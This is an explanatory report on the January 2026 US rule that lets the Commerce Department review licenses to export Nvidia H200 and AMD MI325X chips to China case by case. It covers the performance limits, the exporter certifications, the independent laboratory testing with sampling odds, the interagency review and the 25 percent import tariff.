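# The conditions on US licenses to export Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to China

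## What the January 2026 rule changed

A company needs a US government license to export Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X, both American-designed AI chips, to China. Until January 2026, the government refused almost every application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and decides license applications, changed this policy in a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) (the "January rule"). On January 15, 2026, BIS began to judge applications on their merits if the exporter meets conditions on testing, quantity, US supply, the buyer's security and military use.

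### Export licenses and AI chips

An export license is permission to send particular goods to particular parties abroad for a stated use. Most goods leave the United States without one. BIS requires licenses mainly for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that Congress granted this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that the controls also cover foreign-made goods containing more than a minimal amount of US content. Chips made in Taiwan, as Nvidia's are, can therefore still fall under BIS's controls.

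A license covers only the items, end use and parties that the applicant described, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the applicant's statements when granting it. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations on licensing procedure, a license obtained with a false or misleading statement is void from the day of issue, and BIS may revoke any license without notice. These rules give some force to conditions that consist largely of statements by the exporter.

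The H200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first used for computer graphics that now does most of the heavy calculation in AI. Companies link thousands of GPUs in data centers to train AI models, which means fitting them to huge amounts of data, and to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Nvidia unveiled the H200 two years before the policy change. Reuters noted that it has more high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory packaged with the processor, than its predecessor, the H100. The MI325X is a rival product from AMD, and BIS names both chips as examples of what the rule covers.

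By late 2025 Nvidia's US customers were moving to its newer Blackwell chips, with the Rubin line to follow, and neither Nvidia nor the government presented the H200 as the best chip on sale. But the H200 was still powerful. Members of Congress who questioned the sales in December 2025 wrote that developers were using it to produce frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

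### From the first chip controls to the H200

Before 2022, US chip controls on China mostly targeted named companies, especially Huawei. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to controlling whole classes of advanced chips for the entire country. BIS justified the change in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and logistics, and commit human rights abuses.

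The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia responded to the limits with chips that fell just under them. The October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later, BIS rewrote the limits around a chip's total processing performance and performance density (its computing power relative to its size), which covered the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia then released the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, better suited to running AI models than to training them.

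The US government reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025. On April 9 it told Nvidia that the chip now needed a license, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s. In July the administration assured the company that shipments could resume, and in August BIS granted licenses in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. By then the obstacle was Beijing, where authorities summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-control risks in the H20. Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under the August licenses by its annual report of February 2026.

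On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced in a social media post that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that 25 percent would go to the United States. He said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had "responded positively". Trump complained that the previous administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, according to the Albany Advertiser, and promised AMD and Intel the same treatment. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips remained excluded. Chinese customers would be able to buy an unmodified chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, for the first time. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang had long lobbied against the restrictions, said that offering the chip to vetted customers struck "a thoughtful balance", DW reported. Trump left the details to the Commerce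 Department, which took five weeks to settle them.

### From presumption of denial to case-by-case review

BIS announced the rule on January 13, 2026 and published it two days later, when it took effect. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a draft and invite comments, so the public first saw the rule in its final form. Congress did not vote on it, and BIS could undo it without a vote or public comment.

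Before the January 2026 rule, BIS reviewed applications to ship the H200 and similar chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless it saw an exceptional reason to approve. BIS had clarified in October 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual applications under such a presumption, but the Congressional Research Service cites lawyers who describe the policy as "effectively barring" exports.

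The January rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau, provided the chips fall below limits on both computing power and memory speed. BIS and the other agencies involved now weigh each application without starting from a refusal, but they can still deny a license to an exporter who meets every condition. If an exporter neither supplies the required statements nor commits to supplying them before export, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. Six months later, however, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI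 chips* (2026).

The earlier presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China from a third country, chips transferred from one holder to another inside China, and chips sent to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. For example, the rule does not make it easier for a Chinese technology company to get H200s for a data center in Malaysia.

To qualify for case-by-case review the exporter gives BIS a certification, a signed set of statements with supporting data. The rule spreads its contents over nine numbered paragraphs, which come down to five conditions:

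1. An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
2. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
3. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
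4. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer guards the chips and screens the people who use them, including customers who rent computing power over a network.
5. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no barred party will get remote access to them.

Trump's 25 percent payment is not among them; the government collects it separately, as an import tariff.

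### The government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule briefly and published no analysis of how much computing power China would gain or what the United States would get in return. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argued that export controls should change as technology changes, and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule's stated aim is to keep the United States technologically superior. Its conditions are meant to stop China's advanced computing from overtaking America's and to protect the factory capacity that US buyers depend on.

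The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, defended the policy before the House Science Committee on January 14. Kratsios called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said the policy kept the most valuable chips, Blackwell and Rubin, out of competitors' hands. He said the cap on volume meant that the government was not "opening the floodgates". Asked about nuclear weapon design and military logistics, he replied that China already had chips that could do such work. His reply implies that the added harm is small, but that depends on whether China already has enough of those chips.

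An older argument lay behind the official statements, that it is better to keep China using American technology than to push it toward alternatives. A Chinese company that buys Nvidia's chips builds its software around them, and its money goes to Nvidia instead of helping Huawei improve its own chips. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025), the first report of the decision, described it as a search for middle ground that would keep US technology the world standard. Some Republicans presented the sales as a means of control, since China would come to rely on a second-tier chip that it cannot make at home.

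According to press reports, White House officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system, and they expected Huawei to make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If they were right, withholding the H200 would mostly give Huawei a market. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed this in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick four days after Trump's announcement. Moolenaar wrote that CloudMatrix beats the Nvidia system only by using more than five times as many chips, and that the 910C's key components came from Taiwan and South Korea, a supply that US enforcement had since cut off. He argued that AI development depends on a country's total computing power, and that the United States held roughly 75 percent of the world's. He asked for a briefing on the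 evidence behind the decision by January 15, the day the rule ultimately took effect.

The two sides measured different things. Huawei looks like a near equal in a comparison of single systems but far behind in a count of all the chips China can make or buy. The second measure seems more relevant to a policy about how many chips to sell, and it favors Moolenaar's side.

### The first objections

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China on January 14, the day after BIS announced the rule. All three witnesses opposed the sales: Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; Jon Finer, who held the same post under President Biden; and Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass. Cass opened by reading a passage on the need to deny adversaries access to advanced AI computing, then revealed that it came word for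 word from the Trump administration.

Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, called the rule's conditions "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough". Pottinger argued that the H200 would help China's armed forces in areas including nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous drones and command networks, and would help subsidized Chinese companies take business from American ones. Pottinger also rejected the idea that Beijing would become "addicted" to American chips. Days earlier, Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, had said that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". As evidence that chips were China's real bottleneck, Pottinger quoted Chinese AI scientists, including one at Alibaba who put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within five years at 20 percent at most. People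 who want more chips have a motive to stress the shortage, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had called China "nanoseconds" behind, has a motive to play it down. But China's spending on its own chip industry, including nearly $70 billion in new subsidies in December 2025, fits Pottinger's reading better than Huang's.

Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, objected to bargaining over export controls as much as to exporting the chips. Chinese officials had pressed for years to link export controls to trade disputes, and the Biden administration had refused on the principle that national security measures were not negotiable. Finer urged Congress to keep to that principle. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of having already abandoned it to settle a tariff war.

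The committee's Republicans were more divided than the witnesses. Brian Mast, the chairman, warned that China would likely overtake the United States if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely", yet he repeatedly answered Democrats by citing the rule's conditions, especially the exclusion of military users. Bill Huizenga of Michigan welcomed the rule but said rules are "only as good as your willingness to enforce them", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Pottinger doubted that anyone could enforce the ban on military use.

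On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let H200s into China. Both sides had argued as if China would buy whatever the United States agreed to sell. A week later, the same committee approved a bipartisan bill that would let Congress review AI chip exports much as it reviews arms sales and would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

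## Which chips qualify and how an application is judged

A chip must fall below two limits to qualify for case-by-case review. Its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, must be less than 21,000. Its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for these figures, but the two chips it names as examples fall below both limits.

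### Working out the two limits

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which the industry counts as two operations. They can do this with numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster but less precisely, with numbers stored in 8 bits. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) allow for this by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

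A chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP at both bit lengths. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The EAR count only the speed without sparsity, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, about a quarter below the limit. Using the data sheet's figure by mistake would give 31,664, which is over the limit.

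AMD's data sheet for the MI325X lists 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. This gives a TPP of 20,919, which is 81 points, or 0.4 percent, below the limit. The chip is about 8 percent below the memory limit.

Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip of the newer Blackwell generation, fails both tests by a wide margin.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP (limit: 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit: 6,500) | Qualifies |
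|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Weaker chips also qualify, such as Nvidia's H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory. The H200 has almost seven times the computing power of the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368.

The memory limit matters mostly for running AI models. To generate text, a chip has to read much of the model from memory for each new word or part of a word, so memory speed often determines how fast the model responds. A limit on TPP alone would miss chips built for this work, such as the H20.

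BIS set no limit on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips and devices. Unlike the A800 and H800, the H200 can therefore go to China with its links at full speed, which helps a buyer combine thousands of chips to train a large model. The lack of an interconnect limit also leaves a small gap in the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s. BIS counts all memory attached to a chip, inside or outside its package, except memory reached over an interconnect if the applicant has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. A designer could in principle move memory behind such a link to stay under the limit, but BIS would be able to see this because the applicant must report both figures.

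### Whether the chip must already be on sale

The summary at the top of the January rule adds a requirement that the chips were "commercially available in the United States" when BIS published the rule on January 15, 2026. The operative text, which amends the EAR, does not repeat this requirement. The law firms Covington (2026) and Morgan Lewis (*BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for*, 2026) nevertheless list it among the things an exporter must certify. Morgan Lewis interprets it as excluding chips designed solely for export. The codified regulations contained no such item in late August 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules.

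President Trump said that Blackwell chips were excluded, but the operative text excludes them only by their performance, so a smaller Blackwell chip could be eligible. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. A version with one of them would have a TPP of about 18,000 and memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, and would pass both performance tests.

If Nvidia sold such a chip only in China, the volume cap would block the exports, because the cap is half of US shipments and there would be none. But Nvidia could launch the chip in the United States first and raise the cap through sales there. The chip would then qualify under the operative text but not under the summary. BIS could still refuse the license, and the summary suggests that it would, but an exporter could fairly argue that the regulations require case-by-case review.

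### Which shipments the new policy covers

The new policy depends on where the end user is, so an American company's data center in Shanghai is eligible on the same terms as a Chinese company's.

Hong Kong counts as China, although the January rule does not mention it. BIS stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination in December 2020, after the US government ended the territory's special trade status. China still includes Hong Kong for US export control purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of a later rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). A buyer in Hong Kong can therefore receive H200s under the same conditions as one in Beijing. Macau remains a separate destination, so BIS always names it separately.

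The presumption of denial still applies to the obvious ways of avoiding the conditions. If Nvidia applied to send an H200 from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China, BIS would normally refuse, even if the same buyer could get the same chip from the United States. It would also normally refuse a reexport, in which a holder in a third country sends the chip to China. A Chinese company that wants to sell its H200s to another Chinese company needs a new license and faces the same presumption, even if the second company could have bought chips from the United States.

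Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China because direct shipments from abroad are blocked. The law firms Covington and Baker McKenzie (2026) both point out that this allows an independent laboratory to test the chips on US soil and the government to collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

Chinese-owned companies abroad also still face the presumption of denial. The license requirement for them is older than the January rule, as BIS introduced it in November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, which gave some exporters reason to wonder whether the 2023 requirement still applied. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) explained that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion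 Rule and that exporters should keep applying for licenses.

In November 2026, BIS addressed Chinese companies that rent computing power from someone else's data center abroad, which the provisions described above did not cover (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 758 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for US-owned companies. BIS's summary of the rule lists no change to the policy on H200 exports to China itself.

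The January rule's case-by-case policy overlapped with an existing presumption of denial in the EAR for companies headquartered in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia and Iran. Most buyers in China are headquartered there, so the new policy would have been almost useless if the presumption had also applied. BIS therefore wrote that when an application meets the criteria of more than one policy, "this licensing policy" applies, which Baker McKenzie read as the case-by-case one. BIS made a matching change to separate controls on supercomputers so that an application could not pass under one section and fail automatically under another. These changes do not extend to other countries in the group.

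### What the exporter files

Under *Part 748* of the EAR, which covers license applications, only a person in the United States can apply for a license to export from the country. The applicant must be the exporter, meaning the US party that controls the shipment, and must name everyone involved in the transaction. The exporter files through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. BIS accepts paper forms only in special cases, such as when the applicant has no internet access.

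An ordinary application describes the goods, the parties and the intended use. For an H200 or similar chip, the exporter adds the certification, whose contents BIS sets out in paragraph (dd)(1) of supplement no. 2 to part 748. Its nine items correspond to the five conditions as follows:

| Item | What the exporter provides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Number of units shipped to US customers; the chip's specifications; an explanation of any changes to them since launch | Testing; volume cap |
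| (ii) | Data showing that exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity | US supply |
| (iii) | Evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within half of US shipments, measured in TPP | Volume cap |
| (iv) | Confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no barred party is involved or will get remote access | No military use |
| (v) | The buyer's description of how it screens customers | Buyer's security |
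| (vi) | A list of intended remote users in or from China and seven other places | Buyer's security |
| (vii) | For buyers that rent out computing power, verification that they follow limits on remote access and on sharing trained models | Buyer's security; no military use |
| (viii) | A description of physical security at the buyer's site | Buyer's security |
| (ix) | Confirmation that an independent US laboratory will check every shipment, with the laboratory's name and address | Testing |

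The specifications in item (i) are TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in the chip's package, and peak power consumption. The laboratory compares the chips with all of these figures except power consumption, and the exporter uses the figures to identify which chips count toward the volume cap. An exporter that changed a chip for China would have to explain the change in item (i).

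The conditions that protect the US market rest on firmer evidence than those meant to keep the chips away from China's armed forces, partly because BIS asks for stronger proof. The exporter must supply "evidence" on the volume cap and "supporting data" on US supply, but it only has to "confirm" on military use and "describe" on physical security. The exporter also knows its own sales and factory orders well, but depends on the Chinese buyer for most of what it reports about security and use. For item (vii), BIS expressly allows the exporter to verify the facts through the buyer.

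An applicant may promise the certification and file it later, before export. This makes sense for laboratory results, since a laboratory cannot test a shipment before it exists. But BIS did not limit the option to testing. As written, it would let officials approve a license before they had seen the list of remote users or the description of the buyer's screening. Officials could also wait for the documents, and a cautious reviewer would have good reason to. The exporter still cannot ship until it has filed the certification through SNAP-R.

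### How the agencies reach a decision

A 1995 executive order gives the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review license applications alongside BIS, and part 750 of the EAR sets out the procedure. BIS normally has nine days to check an application and refer it to the other departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. The government should decide within 90 days or send the case to the president. Certain delays, including pre-license checks on the foreign buyer, do not count toward the 90 days, so a difficult application can take much longer.

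If the departments disagree, the case goes up through as many as four levels:

1. The **Operating Committee** discusses the application. Its chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision after hearing the other departments and does not need a majority.
2. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the **Advisory Committee on Export Policy**, where officials at assistant secretary level decide by majority vote. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must make the appeal.
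3. The next appeal goes to the **Export Administration Review Board**, where the secretaries of the departments vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair.
4. The **president** has the final word.

Under this procedure, a Commerce official can approve a license at the first level over the objections of all three other departments unless one of them appeals. At the next level, the three can outvote Commerce. It is doubtful that they would do so on H200s, because the president, who is at the top of the process, announced the sales himself, and later reports described pressure to approve licenses over other agencies' objections.

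The departments also have little published guidance on what to weigh. The January rule sets out how an application qualifies for case-by-case review, but not when a complete application should be approved. An official who wants to refuse a license now has to justify turning down a buyer who may have submitted everything BIS asked for. The outcome could therefore depend on who reviews the application.

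### Conditions in the rule and terms in the license

The nine items are public conditions that every exporter must meet to get a case-by-case review. Any license BIS grants also has its own terms. It covers particular buyers and a particular quantity or value of goods, and BIS can add requirements, such as having the exporter report on deliveries or the buyer keep the chips at a certain site. These terms bind the exporter even if the January rule contains nothing like them.

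The public rarely sees the terms of individual licenses. Under BIS's rules, information that the government obtains for licensing stays confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the head of BIS approves its release. Outsiders learn about the terms of H200 licenses mostly from companies' statements and press reports. A license could allow far fewer chips than the volume cap does, and outsiders could not tell from the rule. The published rules also may not include every term. For the H20 licenses in August 2025, the government's 15 percent share of the proceeds was not in the EAR.

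Some of the nine items still apply after BIS grants the license. The exporter reports the number of chips shipped to US customers as of the application date, but it also promises not to fill Chinese orders if this would delay American ones, and to have a laboratory check every shipment. It must keep those promises for as long as it ships under the license. A false statement can void the license and lead to penalties, but a promise that was honest when made and later became impractical is harder to deal with. The January rule requires a new laboratory confirmation before each shipment but not new supply figures, so testing is the only condition with a built-in check after approval.

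## Testing by an independent US laboratory

Before each shipment of H200s or similar chips leaves for China, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter told BIS. The laboratory tests only the hardware and does not assess what a buyer could do with it. The Standard's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* described this as a check of the chips' "technical AI capabilities", which readers could mistake for a test of AI models.

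The testing condition also gives the government a way to collect its 25 percent tariff on the chips.

### What the laboratory measures

The laboratory checks four figures from the license application. For the H200, Nvidia's data sheet gives these values:

| Measure | Meaning | H200 | Limit for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Trillions of operations per second × bit length | 15,832 | 21,000 |
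| Total DRAM bandwidth | Rate of data exchange with all the chip's memory, inside or outside its package | 4,800 GB/s | 6,500 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Rate of data exchange, in both directions combined, over all the chip's connections beyond its package | 1,028 GB/s | None |
| Copackaged DRAM capacity | Amount of memory in the same package as the processor | 141 GB | None |

The H200's interconnect figure consists of 900 GB/s for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, and 128 GB/s for the connection to the rest of the server. A chip can contain slightly more memory than software can use, and because BIS did not define copackaged DRAM capacity, it is unclear which amount counts.

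The laboratory compares the chips with the application, not with the limits. If an exporter listed a TPP of 15,832 and the laboratory measured 17,000, the chip would fail the test even though it is well below the limit of 21,000. This makes sense because a license covers only the goods described in the application.

TPP is probably the hardest of the four to check. The EAR base it on a chip's theoretical peak speed, which depends on the number of arithmetic units, the operations each unit completes per clock cycle, and the clock speed. Real programs run below this peak because the units spend part of their time waiting for data. A speed test that beat the stated figure would prove that the exporter had understated it, but a slower result would not prove the figure correct. The laboratory therefore also has to establish how many units are active and how fast the clock can run. Precision matters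 most for AMD's MI325X, which would exceed the TPP limit if its clock were just 0.4 percent faster than stated.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, it told the press that testing would verify a product's "performance and security". The rule's operative text contains no security test. The laboratory does not have to look for hidden functions or software flaws, or check whether a user could tamper with the chip. BIS asks it to confirm the chips' "technical capabilities and functions" as described in the application. These might include a security feature if the exporter listed one, but exporters do not have to list any.

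The White House also called the stop in the United States a "security review", according to the Congressional Research Service. That wording could hurt Nvidia's sales by giving Chinese authorities another reason to be suspicious of the chips. They had already questioned the company about tracking and remote-control risks in the H20.

### From the sample to the certificate

Testing takes place in four steps:

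1. The exporter chooses a laboratory and confirms to BIS that it will review every shipment.
2. The chips arrive in the United States, and the laboratory takes a sample from the batch.
3. The laboratory compares the sample with the application and gives the exporter a certificate if the figures are accurate.
4. The exporter files the certificate with BIS, along with the laboratory's name and US address, and may then ship the chips under its license.

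Although every shipment must be tested, the Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule allows the laboratory to test a "representative sampling" of a batch rather than every chip. The operative text does not mention sampling, and neither part sets a minimum sample size, a test method or a margin of error. A laboratory could test either twenty or several hundred chips from a shipment of ten thousand, and could argue in both cases that the sample was representative.

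The certificate goes to the exporter first, and BIS did not say what should happen after a failed test. The exporter cannot ship without a certificate, but the rule does not expressly require anyone to report the failure. An exporter might try a second laboratory without telling BIS about the first. BIS reserved the right to check certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It could therefore ask for the full results, but it would need a reason to ask.

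BIS forecast a "minimal increase" in paperwork for exporters, who have to report the test results. It did not estimate what the tests would cost or how long they would delay a shipment.

### Which laboratories qualify

Exporters may use any laboratory that meets these criteria:

- It has its headquarters in the United States.
- It is not under the control of a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or of a company whose ultimate parent is based there.
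- It carries out the tests in the customs territory of the United States.
- It has no ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the Chinese buyer or anyone else involved in the transaction, and gains nothing from the export except its fee.
- It has the expertise to check the chips' specifications.

The headquarters requirement rules out some of the world's largest testing companies, including SGS of Switzerland and Intertek of Britain, unless a subsidiary headquartered in the US qualifies. BIS did not require laboratories to hold any particular accreditation.

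The ban on financial ties stops a laboratory from owning part of Nvidia but does not expressly stop Nvidia from owning part of a laboratory. This gap is probably small, because a laboratory owned by Nvidia would arguably gain from the export, and BIS calls in its introduction for laboratories "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers".

The laboratory still has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the exporter chooses and pays it. A laboratory that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as company auditors do. The pressure could be stronger here than in auditing because so few companies make chips of this kind, and losing Nvidia as a client could mean losing most of the work.

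BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, by writing to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS that they have chosen another qualified laboratory. BIS did not say whether shipments that the disqualified laboratory had already certified could still go ahead.

The names of the laboratories that have tested H200s are not public, and neither is how long the tests took. Exporters give the names to BIS, which keeps licensing information confidential. Nvidia (2026) wrote in its August 2026 quarterly report that its licenses require an inspection in the United States, but did not name the inspector.

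The dates of the first exports are weak evidence of how fast the testing was, because Chinese import restrictions were also holding up sales. On February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Exports had begun by July 14, AsiaOne reported. If the exporter followed the rule, a laboratory had certified at least one shipment by then.

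### What a sample can catch

Suppose that a share *p* of the chips in a large batch are more powerful than the exporter stated, and that the laboratory tests *n* chips picked at random. The chance that it finds at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips deviate, 100 samples find at least one about 63 percent of the time, and 300 samples about 95 percent of the time. The chances for other cases are:

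| Share of chips that deviate | 10 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 percent | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1 percent | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Testing a few hundred samples would make it very risky to hide a useful number of stronger chips in a shipment. One percent of a 10,000-chip shipment is only 100 chips, which would not help much in training a large AI model. If an exporter included 1,000 stronger chips, a sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal them, but a sample of ten would miss them about a third of the time, so the lack of a minimum sample size matters.

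The calculation also depends on random selection, which BIS did not require. An exporter that could predict which boxes the laboratory would open could put the stronger chips in the others. The laboratory therefore has to choose the sample, as BIS's introduction provides.

If an exporter misdescribes a whole model, a competent test of any one chip would show it, because every chip would deviate from the application. For example, a company might design a new chip for China and understate its TPP to get below 21,000.

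A removable limit would be harder to detect. A manufacturer could slow a chip down with software that the buyer could later remove, and a laboratory that tested the chip only as delivered would measure the lower speed. BIS asks about the chip's "capabilities", which suggests that the laboratory should find out what the hardware can do without the limit, but the rule does not state this explicitly.

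The test adds little for the H200, because Nvidia had published the chip's specifications and customers had been using it long before the January rule. BIS could compare an application with the data sheet without having a chip tested. The test is more useful for future chips made for the Chinese market, whose specifications outsiders have had no chance to check.

The laboratory also has no role after the chips leave the United States, when a buyer could pass them on to someone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) stresses this risk. BIS could have made the test more useful against it by requiring the laboratory to record serial numbers, so that an inspector in China could check whether a chip came from a licensed shipment.

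### The detour through the United States

The Trump administration required H200s made in Taiwan to pass through the United States before going to buyers in China, according to a Reuters report cited in HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*.

President Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff is 25 percent of the imported chips' value and took effect on January 15, the same day as the January rule. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), by lawyers at Covington, notes that chips imported for the required tests would presumably owe the tariff. Nvidia's August report confirmed that H200s shipped under its licenses owe it.

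Hardly any American buyers pay the 25% tariff, because the proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and lets the Commerce Secretary add other uses. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a tariff on a narrow set of chips "not intended for use in the United States".

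The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared the tariff with the January rule and found that only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both (CNAS, 2026). An exporter could therefore apply to sell the older H100 to China and would need the same laboratory test, but would apparently not owe the tariff.

Companies that import goods only to export them again can often avoid US tariffs. One way is "drawback", a refund of the tariff after export. The proclamation doesn't allow drawback, and neither do earlier tariffs on steel and aluminum imposed under the same law. With drawback, Nvidia could reclaim most of the tariff as soon as the chips left for China.

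Another way is to use a foreign trade zone, a site in the United States where companies can store and process imported goods before paying any tariff. Companies normally owe no tariff on goods they ship from a zone to another country. But BIS requires testing inside the customs territory, and these zones count as outside it for tariff purposes, so testing chips in a zone would probably not meet the condition.

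The tariff also adds a commercial risk for Nvidia, which owes it when the chips enter the United States, before knowing whether China will let them in. If Chinese customs turned a shipment away, Nvidia could not recover the tariff through drawback.

### How much the government collects

When Trump announced the H200 sales, he did not say what the government's 25 percent was a share of. Many reports described it as a share of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. The tariff is a percentage of the chips' value at import, which can be much lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

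US customs law normally values goods at the price paid when they are sold for export to the United States. If Nvidia buys finished chips from its manufacturers in Taiwan and imports them, that could be the manufacturers' price. Suppose the import value is $12,000 and the Chinese customer pays $30,000. The tariff would be $3,000, or 10 percent of the sale. Nvidia has not disclosed the import value of its H200s, so outsiders cannot tell how close the tariff comes to the share that Trump promised.

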